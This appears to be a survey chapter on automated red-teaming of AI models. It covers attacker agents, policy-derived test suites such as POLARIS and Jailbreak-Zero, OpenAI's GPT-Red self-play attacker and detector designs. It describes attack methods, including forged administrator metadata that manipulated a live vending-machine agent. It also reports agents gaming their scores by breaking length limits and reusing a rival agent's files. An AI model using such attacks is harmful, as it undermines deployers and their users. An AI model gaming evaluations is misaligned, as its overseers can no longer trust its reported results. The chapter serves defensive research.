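An agent that starts with a library of published attacks may invent new attacks or only recombine the published ones, and researchers can test which by removing the library. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Claudini* with agents that design white-box attacks, which need access to the target's weights. The agents wrote optimisation algorithms, and each algorithm searched for a string of tokens that would force the target to produce a chosen output. The score was a loss, L = −Σ log p(tᵢ), where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the target assigns to each token of that output, given everything before it, so a loss of zero means the target is certain to produce the output.

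Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 when it could read 33 known methods and their results, and 2.12 when it started with only one known method. For GPT-5.5, the losses were 1.06 and 6.03. The agents had internet access, and Opus found another published method online, so even the one-method condition did not test them starting from nothing.

Agents given the library still beat every method in it. On 40 new harmful requests, their best algorithm got past one of OpenAI's safety classifiers 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method with the same computing budget. Panfilov and colleagues traced most of this progress to combining published methods and tuning their settings, and wrote that they "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty". The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search moving again. The researchers suspect that their set-up partly explains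 the lack of novelty, because the agent could only test complete attacks and not explore half-formed ideas.

Yuan and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the stronger of AgenticRed's two starting systems. The search stopped improving after the second generation. They call some of the evolved strategies emergent, but also trace them to published research and report that the designs kept converging on the same techniques. Two techniques appeared in all ten generations of one run, and a third appeared in eight.

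AutoRISE's record of finding new techniques is mixed. In the Standard run, 90% of the successful jailbreaks used three of the nine techniques that the researchers had put in the starting program. Those techniques almost never worked on the targets in the Frontier run, where 97% of the successes came from two techniques that the agent added. But the agent's instructions included a list of attack techniques and hints for frontier models, so these additions are weak evidence that it can invent techniques. In the separate test on GPT-4.1, the agent with full access wrote eight new prompt generators, most of which presented the harmful request as institutional paperwork. They closely resemble structured-policy exploits, and the agent made them by combining techniques it already had.

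For a developer, a recombined attack that works matters as much as an original one. The lack of novelty is a bigger problem for coverage, because if agents keep reusing published ideas, a model that withstands their attacks may still be vulnerable to a kind that nobody has written about.

The agents did find original ways to game their scores. After one of Panfilov and colleagues' agents ran out of real improvements, it made the attack string longer than allowed and tried many random seeds until one happened to score well. Its training score improved, but its results on new requests did not. Another agent found a competing agent's files on the same computers and began building on its solutions, so the researchers stopped the run and rewound it. An agent's own record of progress is therefore poor evidence without a test on cases it has not seen.

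### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Automated testing would be much less useful if attackers could only break models weaker than themselves. The experiments here give partial evidence on whether this limit exists, mostly from swapping one model for another.

A better attacking model usually raises the success rate. When Mao and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Qwen-3.7-Max as the researcher, success against the same target fell from 86% to 70% in one environment and by about 4 and 6 points in the other two. Yuan and colleagues found that the model designing the attack systems mattered more than the model writing the prompts. AgenticRed still beat its baselines with a weaker prompt writer, but it fell short of its best results when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the designer.

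General ability is a poor predictor of skill at attacking. GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three attackers that Chao and colleagues compared, but it had the lowest success rate, at 69%, compared with 88% for the open model Mixtral. They suggest that its safety training interfered and that it followed the required format less reliably. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and clearly better than GPT-5.5.

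The effect of a target's ability is hard to separate from the effect of its safety training. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4 but only 4% to Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model with heavy safety training. AutoRISE's success rates of 88% on GPT-4.1-mini and 3% on GPT-5.2 could differ because of either ability or safety training. Measuring the effect of the gap in ability between attacker and target would require testing many pairs, with safety training held roughly constant.

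### From benchmark scores to deployed products

Benchmarks rank attackers well if every attacker gets the same targets, judge and budget. Panfilov and colleagues met this standard by fixing the amount of computation per attack. The comparison of TAP with PAIR only partly met it. On GPT-4-Turbo, TAP succeeded 84% of the time and PAIR 44%, and TAP used fewer queries. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded 60% of the time and PAIR 24%, but TAP averaged 116 queries to PAIR's 55, so some of its lead may come from the extra queries.

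The success rates do not carry over to a real deployment, because they change with the setup even when the attacks stay the same. When Mao and colleagues tried concepts from the DTap environment in two others, the concepts succeeded 53.7% of the time in one and 7.7% in the other. Moving concepts between Claude Code and Codex lowered the success rate by 6 to 9 points compared with concepts discovered on the agent under attack. Filters also affect success rates, though not always by much. When Mehrotra and colleagues put Meta's Llama Guard filter in front of GPT-4-Turbo's replies, TAP's success rate fell only from 84% to 80%, but its average number of queries rose by half.

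A company that blocks accounts after repeated suspicious messages might stop a search that needs 34 queries, but a benchmark without accounts doesn't test this. A success rate also doesn't measure how many people will attack or how much damage a successful attack would do. Lists of generally harmful requests don't cover the invented shop's refund rule, so to test it, the shop's developers would have to run a search agent against their own assistant with its filters in place.

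## Experiments that generate tests from a written policy

In most of the experiments so far, the search agents' goals came from a fixed list of harmful requests such as HarmBench. The alternative is to generate tests for each rule in a written policy. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach because a fixed list can't contain every risk, is slow to update when the policy changes, and lets a developer train a model to refuse the listed requests without making it safer on others.

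Testers who work from a written policy also have to report coverage, the share of its rules that their tests reach. A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a model follows the policy if every test targeted the same two rules.

### A refund rule as a set of tests

Suppose the invented shop writes its refund rule out in full. The assistant may refund up to 20 dollars per order, within 30 days of delivery, to the card that paid, once the customer has confirmed the amount. Staff handle everything else. Each clause gives at least two tests:

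| Clause | The assistant should not pay | The assistant should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 dollars per order | Customer asks for 35 dollars | Customer asks for 15 dollars |
| Within 30 days of delivery | Order arrived 45 days ago | Order arrived 10 days ago |
| To the card that paid | Customer wants a gift card | Customer wants the money back on the card |
| After the customer confirms | Customer only asks what the refund would be | Customer asks, then agrees |

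A generic list of harmful requests would test none of the four clauses. A list written for shops would probably test the 20-dollar limit but might cover no other clause, leaving 75% of the policy's clauses untested. The last column catches an assistant that passes the other tests by refusing every refund.

Combinations matter too. Two requests for 15 dollars on the same order are each under the limit but break it together.

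The tester can also deliver each request in several ways: plainly, with a hard-luck story, with a claim that staff approved it, or as a block of fake refund settings. A structured-policy exploit, such as the fake settings, is a way of delivering a request, so tests can cover every clause of the policy without including this kind of attack. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that evaluations should report coverage of attack techniques alongside the success rate. It cites an experiment in which the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after a model was trained on generated attacks clustered around two templates.

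### POLARIS: from policy text to test queries

In May 2026, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, automated the process for rules about content. Their system, POLARIS, starts from the usage policies of nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits each clause into single prohibitions. A ban on distributing drugs or firearms becomes two rules.
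2. The model picks out the people, objects and actions in each rule and writes the rule as a logical formula, ∀x, y: P(x, y) ⇒ Violation(Rᵢ). This means that any x and y meeting the conditions P violate rule i. The shop's limit would become ∀r: Refund(r) ∧ Over20(r) ∧ ¬ByStaff(r) ⇒ Violation(R₁).
3. The software joins the formulas into one graph, with people and objects as points and actions as links. It merges near-synonyms such as "client" and "user", and a model adds connections the policy never states, for example that private information includes medical records.
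4. A random walk through the graph picks out a scenario, which may combine several rules.
5. Another model, a version of Llama 3 without its safety training, turns the scenario into a question with an innocent-looking context.

The run produced 28,660 queries for about $71 in under five hours. Each query stays linked to the rules it came from, so a failure can be traced to a clause. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes an earlier system, IntellAgent, that already used graphs of policy rules to generate tests for service agents.

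Errors can enter at the second step. A model acting as judge rated 92% of the formulas logically correct. POLARIS discards formulas that are malformed or contradict themselves. Lu and colleagues say this effectively removes the problem, but a consistent formula can still mean something different from the clause.

POLARIS has at least one query for every clause in all 13 policy sources with reported results. This is almost guaranteed, because the software builds its queries from the clauses. Among existing query lists, AirBench 2024 covers every clause in nine of the 13 sources and at least 87.5% in each of the others, while MaliciousInstruct covers only 46% of OpenAI's clauses.

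Some queries also match their clauses only loosely. One clause missing from the LLM-Fuzz list forbids extracting content from Mistral's products by unapproved methods. Lu and colleagues present a query about counterfeit money as filling this gap. The query's scenario combined that clause with a ban on helping illegal acts, but only the ban on helping illegal acts is recognisable in the query.

Two further scores compare POLARIS with existing lists. Software converts every query into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measures the distance d between queries. The coverage score is the weighted share of an existing list that has a POLARIS query nearby:

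Coverage = Σ wᵢ · 1[minⱼ d(bᵢ, gⱼ) ≤ τ]

Here bᵢ is a query from the existing list, gⱼ is a POLARIS query and τ is the largest distance that counts as nearby. The weight wᵢ is larger for queries unlike the rest of their own list, so a cluster of near-duplicates doesn't dominate. Novelty is the weighted share of POLARIS queries with nothing nearby in the existing list.

Both scores depend heavily on τ. At τ = 0.6, POLARIS covers 93% of HarmBench, and 35% of its queries are new. At τ = 0.4, it covers 45%, and 96% of its queries are new. Compared with AirBench at τ = 0.6, only 6% of the POLARIS queries are new.

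The logic and the graph each improve the results modestly. When the researchers skipped the logic and gave a model only the policy text, 88.9% of its queries matched the policy, compared with 92.9% for the full system. Removing the graph lowered average coverage of the existing lists from 94.9% to 93.2% at the loosest threshold and from 60.5% to 55.1% at the strictest.

Lu and colleagues then attacked six open models. The table gives the successes counted by one of their judges, GPT-5-mini. The percentages are correct only if each model received the whole batch.

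| Target | POLARIS successes | Share of 28,660 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 4,344 | 15% | AirBench, 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 832 | 3% | SOS-Bench, 1,034 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,716 | 13% | AirBench, 1,391 |
| Mistral-7B | 13,722 | 48% | AirBench, 2,850 |
| Qwen-7B | 11,150 | 39% | Curiosity, 2,294 |
| Vicuna-7B | 8,045 | 28% | AirBench, 1,945 |

The researchers chose counts over rates because they wanted to find as many failures as possible with few resources. Counts favour POLARIS over AirBench and SOS-Bench, which are much shorter fixed lists. Curiosity, an automated attacker, is the fairer comparison because it sent as many queries as POLARIS. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, POLARIS had more successes than Curiosity on every target. On Llama-2, however, a different judge counted 11,055 successes for Curiosity and 1,678 for POLARIS, while GPT-5-mini counted only 20 for Curiosity.

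The six targets are small, old models. On the newer Qwen3-8B, POLARIS had 4,389 successes with GPT-5-mini as the judge but only 520 with DeepSeek-R1, fewer than AirBench's 1,390 with DeepSeek-R1.

### Jailbreak-Zero: success, diversity and readability

In January 2026, Hu and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University published a method that uses much broader rules, the 14 categories of unsafe content in Meta's Llama Guard policy, such as privacy and hate. An attacker model, Gemma 3, reads one category's description and writes 20,000 prompts for it without any human-written jailbreak strategies. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, answers each prompt five times, and a prompt counts as successful only if the judge finds all five answers unsafe.

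A category counts as covered when more than 10% of its prompts succeed. High coverage therefore means that the target is vulnerable in many categories, whereas in POLARIS it only means that the tests are thorough. The 10% threshold also gives little information about individual clauses, since a category can pass it on a few topics.

Hu and colleagues also measured diversity and fidelity. Diversity is the number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts in a category. Fidelity is their measure of how readable the attack prompts are and how closely they resemble what real users type. It is the perplexity of real users' prompts divided by that of the attack prompts, where perplexity measures how poorly a language model trained on real prompts predicts a text.

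These goals compete. Repeating one strong trick raises the success rate but lowers diversity, and phrasing no customer would use raises it but lowers fidelity. The researchers fine-tuned the attacker on pairs of better and worse prompts, and changed the balance by changing how they selected the pairs:

| Attacker | Categories covered | Average success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
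| Not fine-tuned | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Tuned for success | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Success and diversity | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Success and fidelity | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| All three | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

The attacker tuned for all three beats the original on every measure, but it succeeds somewhat less often than the attacker tuned for success alone. Hu and colleagues call the result Pareto-optimal, meaning that no measure could improve without another getting worse. Comparing a few settings can't establish that, but it does show that a tester can choose how to balance the measures. Hu and colleagues recommend favouring coverage when looking for risks, diversity when collecting training data, and fidelity when estimating how often real users will get harmful answers.

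The attacker also remained effective as the target improved. In each of two rounds, the target trained on the previous attacks, and the attacker then trained against the updated target. The attacker's success rate fell only from 48.4% to 39.4% over the two rounds.

The method had its highest success rates on HarmBench, a fixed list of requests. It succeeded on 99.5% of requests to GPT-4o and 96.0% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 39.0% and 3.0% for PAIR. A request counted as a success if at least one of 30 tries worked. Those 30 were the best of 1,000 drafts for each request, after trial runs on two open models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both old, and the result is stronger evidence about the value of many low-effort attempts than about policies.

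### CRAFT and τ-break: arguing with a service agent

POLARIS and Jailbreak-Zero test rules about what a model may write, but a shop or an airline also needs to test what its agent does. CRAFT, which IBM researchers presented at EMNLP in 2025, attacks service agents with several cooperating models. A planner analyzes the company's policy to find ways around it, and another model exchanges messages with the agent and adapts to its replies.

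The IBM team built their benchmark, τ-break, on τ-bench, in which simulated customers deal with a service agent that has a written policy, tools and a database. CRAFT did better than generic attacks such as DAN (a role-play jailbreak), emotional manipulation and coercion. This is probably because generic jailbreaks target a model's refusal to do harm, which doesn't apply to refunds, while an attacker who has read the policy can lie about the facts that decide the case. Several simple defences helped but did not stop the attacks.

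CRAFT has access to the policy, so it tests against a well-informed attacker. Customers can often read a refund policy, but not a company's internal instructions. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid the policy from their simulated customers, who had to find its limits by talking. The researchers wrote 17 attack scenarios first, then made sure the shop's policy explicitly forbade what each attacker wanted. In one scenario, the customer wants a refund as a new gift card, sent to an outside email address without approval. In the matching harmless task, the customer asks for the refund on a gift card already in the account.

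Averaged over six models, these attacks raised the failure rate by 17.5% over four earlier methods. Having the customer complete an unrelated, honest task first raised it by another 17.0%. The two defences Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried lowered it by only 8.4% to 9.4% on average. They also count a failure when the agent resists the attack but then doesn't complete a legitimate request, so these figures are not pure attack success rates. *FraudBench* (2026) applies a similar test to banking agents, where success may mean refusing, escalating or keeping a fraud control in place.

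### Rules that the tests never reach

A test aimed at a rule may still fail to exercise it. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play customers of a flight-booking agent with 20 rules. They measured coverage as the share of rules that the agent broke at least once in 50 conversations. A fixed set of scripted conversations led the agent to break one rule, and a larger model without this training led it to break seven. The best versions of the trained model led it to break 12, or 11 after the researchers replaced an unreliable judge.

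The judge agreed with human labels on only 39.6% of a sample of 208 cases. In that sample, every violation it reported of the rule requiring confirmation before any change to a booking was a false alarm. One version of the attacker learned to trigger these false alarms.

Counting total violations instead of the number of different rules broken would have been misleading even with a perfect judge. The version with the most violations, 1,914 per 100 conversations, found violations of only 11 rules before the correction, because it kept triggering the ones that were easy to break.

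More than 90% of the agent's tool calls were flight searches, so the rules about bookings and cancellations rarely applied. In one conversation, the simulated customer kept asking for eight seats, but the agent never tried to book, so the passenger limit was not tested. A rule may therefore be unbroken because the tests never reached it. A cooperative simulated customer exposed 12 rules, one more than the trained attacker's corrected total, because it completed bookings. Mishra and colleagues suggest combining ordinary tasks with attacks for this reason.

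### Harms the policy leaves out

Tests that cover an entire policy still miss whatever the policy omits. The shop's refund rule doesn't cover reading one customer's address out to another, so no test derived from it would check for that. Lu and colleagues call this limitation "garbage-in, garbage-out". For example, POLARIS covered only 8.9% of SOS-Bench, a list of dangerous scientific questions, at the strictest threshold, because the policies put little emphasis on science. Steering the system towards six scientific subjects raised the figure to 17.1%, but the researchers had to know which subjects were missing.

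Vague rules cause a similar problem because software can't easily check them. "Refund at most 20 dollars" is easy to check, but "treat customers fairly" needs a judge. The monitoring system in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) can check only policies with objective criteria, and any software that compiles a policy into checks on an agent's actions has the same difficulty.

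Open-ended red-teaming can find some of what a policy omits. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends letting people or automated attackers search freely first, then turning successful attacks into repeatable tests and adding them to the policy tests. If an attacker got the shop's assistant to reveal an address, the shop would turn that attack into a test and write the missing privacy rule, from which a system like POLARIS could generate more tests.

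## GPT-Red: an attacker trained by playing against its targets

In Jailbreak-Zero, the attacker and its target took turns training on each other for two rounds. OpenAI applied a similar idea with far more computing power to GPT-Red, an attacker it announced in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the method as self-play: the attacker and a group of targets train at the same time, with rewards to the attacker for breaking the targets and to the targets for resisting. (The paper calls the targets defenders.)

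GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, and the researchers call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described an earlier version of the idea, which used reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser agent.

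OpenAI already trained its models on attacks from people and from untrained attacker models, but those collections are limited in size. GPT-Red is meant to keep supplying new attacks as the targets improve.

### What the attacker can change and see

For indirect injections, GPT-Red can usually edit one tool result or a few unprivileged files that the target will read. For example, it can replace one search result when the target is searching the web, or alter a downloaded market report when the target is making slides. It can't edit privileged files such as the user's AGENTS file, which a coding assistant has good reason to follow, so any policy or approval that GPT-Red writes into a tool result has no real authority. In the invented shop, an attacker with the same limits could write a product review but couldn't change the system prompt or the payment software.

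For direct injections, a higher-ranking message sets a rule, and GPT-Red writes one lower-ranking message to make the target break it. These tasks extend the IH-Challenge dataset. GPT-Red also trains on jailbreaks, some of which span several turns.

GPT-Red normally receives the user's latest message and the original version of the text it will edit. It has no access to the target's weights, but it can query the target a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes receives a full record of what the target did, and often the probabilities the target assigned to each token. An outsider attacking a finished product would usually get much less feedback.

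OpenAI built most of the training tasks by converting ordinary ones. The software interrupts a target while it browses, reads email, calls a developer's functions or writes code, and lets GPT-Red edit the material the target is about to read. GPT-Red's goals include stealing simulated private data, getting the target to run untrusted code and deleting directories. In some tasks the attack has to be an image, such as a scanned document or a banner on a web page.

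### Querying the target

GPT-Red uses a terminal and a tool for querying the target. It saves a draft attack in a file and gives the tool the file's location. The tool inserts the draft at the chosen position, runs the target and returns the results, including feedback from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again. It can also write programs that generate and test many drafts. In one published example, a program tested five versions of an attack five times each.

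Wallace and colleagues tested whether this kind of revision works better than many independent attempts. They used an untrained attacker, a model without the usual safety training, on tasks from IH-Challenge. With the same number of queries, the attacker that could see its earlier results succeeded on more test cases, and its lead grew with more queries. In 2023, Chao and colleagues had seen long PAIR conversations get stuck in repetition, so newer models may make better use of a long history.

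### The self-play loop

Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The software picks a task, its starting files and one of the target models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack must achieve, and gives GPT-Red the permitted information.
3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the target and submits a final attack. The software discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
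5. The software inserts a valid attack into the target's task, and the target continues from there.
6. Separate scores record whether the attack succeeded and whether the target completed its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

GPT-Red and its target usually have asymmetric rewards. In the indirect tasks, GPT-Red is rewarded if a valid attack achieves its goal, while the target is rewarded only if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's work. A target that refused to read search results would be safe from attacks hidden in them, but it would fail tasks that depend on those results. In the direct tasks, the rewards are often symmetric, and a program decides which side won. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red tries to maximise this score, and the target tries to minimise it.

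The checks in step 4 stop GPT-Red from earning rewards by changing things that a real attacker couldn't control, such as how the search tool works. They can require an attack to stay under a length limit or match the format of a normal tool result. For jailbreaks, they reject prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the target to translate or reword it. They also reject prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation. Wallace and colleagues inspected examples and judged the checks highly effective, but this is weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

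Attackers in these experiments still found gaps in the scoring. Some of their direct attacks were harmless requests that broke a rule only because the rule or the scoring program was ambiguous. These attacks, which the researchers call common, count as successes even though the target has not accepted any false authority. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company later improved the grading to remove ambiguity and make it harder to exploit.

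### Trained and frozen attackers

To find out whether training the attacker helps the target, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model against each of three attackers. The first had frozen weights, the second also had frozen weights but could query the target and revise its attacks, and the third trained alongside the target. On separate tests of direct injection, the target that faced the third attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

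The training records suggest why. The attacker's success rate fell when the target learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override the system message came first, and more complex attacks emerged later. A frozen attacker can revise individual attacks, but it doesn't get better at attacking as the target improves.

Later versions of the self-play attacker were better against almost every version of the target, old or new, so the attacker kept its old strategies as it learned new ones. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good at breaking the target it trained against, but it did worse on others and was more likely to repeat itself.

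### Why a single target narrowed the attacks

In preliminary experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Reinforcement learning encourages this. If one trick succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, an attacker that always uses the first earns more reward than one that alternates, so training pushes it to abandon the second. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 had the same problem.

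Adding targets with different weaknesses gives the attacker a reason to probe them. If a second target resists the first trick but falls for the other one, the attacker gets the most reward by querying each target to find out which trick works on it. Wallace and colleagues found that including many targets, especially ones that resisted different types of attack, encouraged this probing.

They also trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen targets, then tested the attacks it found for each target on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which shows that the attacker had adapted to individual targets. This test did not compare GPT-Red with an attacker trained on a single target, so the evidence that more targets produce more variety comes mainly from the preliminary experiments.

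Variety in the attacks matters because the target is trained on them. Edelman and colleagues found that training a model to resist one kind of misleading cue gave it very little protection against another. A target trained against a repetitive attacker would probably be similarly unprotected against other kinds of attack.

GPT-Red produced at least one kind of attack that its developers had not seen before. The attack imitates the target's own reasoning, and in one published example the imitation cited an invented policy. Ye and colleagues independently discovered the same kind of attack at about the same time. GPT-Red's attack is better evidence of invention than the experiments in *Claudini*, where the agents mostly recombined published methods, although OpenAI itself judged the attack to be new.

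### The office vending machine

The AI company Andon Labs built an agent called Vendy that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, changes prices and orders products. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of 50 cents, order a new item worth more than 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

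GPT-Red achieved all three on the live agent. Its attack used forged metadata to present the message as coming from a trusted administrator.

This is a structured-policy exploit against a working product, and it closely resembles the fake refund settings in the invented shop. The agent in *Agents of Chaos* dismissed fake administrator commands to switch off its safety rules, but a price change, like a refund, doesn't look harmful in itself.

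A test of one agent with three goals can't show how common the weakness is. GPT-Red also tested many messages in a simulation that closely matched the live system, including the agent's tool calls, and few outside attackers would have such a simulation. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), adds that the company disclosed the flaws and that tests of new safeguards were under way.

The most direct fix is outside the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends that application code check every tool call against the authenticated user's permissions. Forged metadata in a message would then have no effect on prices, even if the model treated it as genuine.

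### Ten attempts at data theft

The other test outside training targeted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red had to get Codex to leak private data in ten new scenarios. It could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what it learned in one to the others. The researchers gave an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same set-up and ran each attacker three times.

The two attackers made similar progress on the easier scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones. Since GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and both used the same tools, its extra training probably explains the difference. However, the test was small and its target was a smaller model. GPT-Red had also trained on other coding tasks and other kinds of data theft, so the new scenarios resembled problems it had trained on.

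GPT-Red's attacks also worked on models it had not trained against. The researchers saved attacks from its training and replayed them on other GPT versions. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models.

### Training and testing GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, alongside the model's other tasks. For one set of tests, the researchers ran each attack several times against a target and ranked the attacks by average success. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held back one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and left agentic coding out of training entirely.

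| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and agentic coding | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| GPT-Red attacking in a copy of a public competition | Below 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks saved from that competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| Direct attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

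The lowest results come from the hardest tests. Keeping the strongest attacks for evaluation makes the test harder than a random split would. The agentic coding results also show that some of the robustness carried over to a new area. But the same attacker produced both the stronger and weaker attacks, so this split doesn't test GPT-5.6 against a different attacker.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition in the second and third rows. In OpenAI's copy of that competition, GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, far more than the human competitors did. This rate can't be directly compared with the rate of below 4% against the newer model, which is a share of attempts rather than scenarios.

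OpenAI calculates the second figure by dividing successful attacks by all queries to the target, so every failed draft lowers it. According to TechRepublic, the rates were 3.77% for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the smallest. A persistent attacker can still have a good chance of success at a low rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, 50 of them at 3.77% would succeed at least once 85% of the time.

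Direct attacks succeeded much less often than indirect ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and that on the company's hardest direct benchmark it failed a sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. The indirect results matter more for companies deploying agents, because agents constantly read material from strangers.

A model could also get high scores by ignoring every instruction in a file, including the legitimate ones. OpenAI tested for this and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. It attributes the gains to better resistance rather than to refusing legitimate requests.

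### How much of the gain came from GPT-Red

The paper does not compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI had also used earlier versions of the attacker on previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, but with GPT-5.3 according to the company's announcement.

The difference matters because some of the improvement came early. OpenAI lists the share of known injections each model resisted in two older tests. The first places attacks in connected services such as email, and the second in search results and function calls.

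| Model | Connected services | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

Most of the gain in the first test came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If OpenAI only began using the earlier attackers with GPT-5.3, those attackers can't have caused that gain. Stronger attackers are a better fit for the large gain in the second test between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, but these models also differ in other ways. The small experiment with trained and frozen attackers is still the best evidence that self-play causes robustness.

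### Limits of OpenAI's tests

OpenAI built the attacker, most of the targets and most of the tests. It keeps GPT-Red internal so that malicious users can't get the capabilities it was trained for. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, describes this as refusing to release a model that works too well. As a result, outside researchers can't rerun the experiments, and the invented shop's developers couldn't use GPT-Red on their own assistant. TechRepublic concluded that independent tests are needed to show how well the results transfer to other applications.

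Some features of the tests make GPT-5.6 look weaker than it would be in use. Judges make mistakes and some tasks are ambiguous, so on some tests no model could score 100%. The replayed competition also left out system-level defences, such as filters. Wallace and colleagues say this makes the attack success rate higher than real attackers would achieve.

Other features of the testing could make GPT-5.6 Sol look stronger. GPT-Red controls only one message in the final attack, while a real attacker might plant text in several places. GPT-Red has also trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on prompt injection but did only about as well as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests.

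A model that resists GPT-Red's attacks may also remain vulnerable to other forgeries. By either of OpenAI's accounts, GPT-5.4 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. Yet in Edelman and colleagues' tests, it carried out malicious requests in forged user messages nearly as often as those in real ones.

### GPT-6 Astra and attacks from outside OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes further training against an automated attacker. It reports that robustness to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and that robustness to direct attacks reached 99.99%.

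The same document includes a test using attacks from another company, Gray Swan, which runs competitions in attacking AI agents. On 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. The Astra version in this test had safeguards enabled, so the model itself may not account for the whole improvement.

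Astra improved much more on OpenAI's own test, where its failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, while Gray Swan's figure fell by a factor of about three. The different measures explain little of this gap, because converting Gray Swan's figures to rates per attempt, again assuming independence, gives a fall from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a factor of 3.5. One likely reason for the gap is that Astra trained against attacks similar to GPT-Red's. Another is that Gray Swan's set contains selected attacks, while OpenAI's average includes GPT-Red's failed drafts. In either case, the GPT-Red score alone would overstate Astra's progress against other attackers.

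Models can also reach low attack success rates without training against GPT-Red. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Astra may have faced different attacks, so these figures don't show which company's model is more robust.

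## Experiments on detectors that read prompts, answers and internal activity

Even the most robust models in OpenAI's and Gray Swan's tests sometimes obeyed an attacker. Detectors give developers another way to stop the attacks that get past a model's training. There are five main designs:

| Design | What it reads | What it learns from | What it produces | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A message or document | Nothing, because people write the patterns | Match or no match | In front of the model |
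| Small text classifiers | A message, document or tool result | Texts labelled as attacks or harmless | A score from 0 to 1 | In front of the model, or between a tool and an agent |
| Guard models | A written policy and the text to check | Examples of applying a supplied policy | A verdict, often after written reasoning | Before or after the model, or on stored logs |
| Constitutional Classifiers | The prompt and the answer so far | Synthetic examples generated from written rules | A score that can stop the answer | Alongside the model as it writes |
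| Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Labelled prompts or conversations | A score, often at every token | Inside the software that runs the model |

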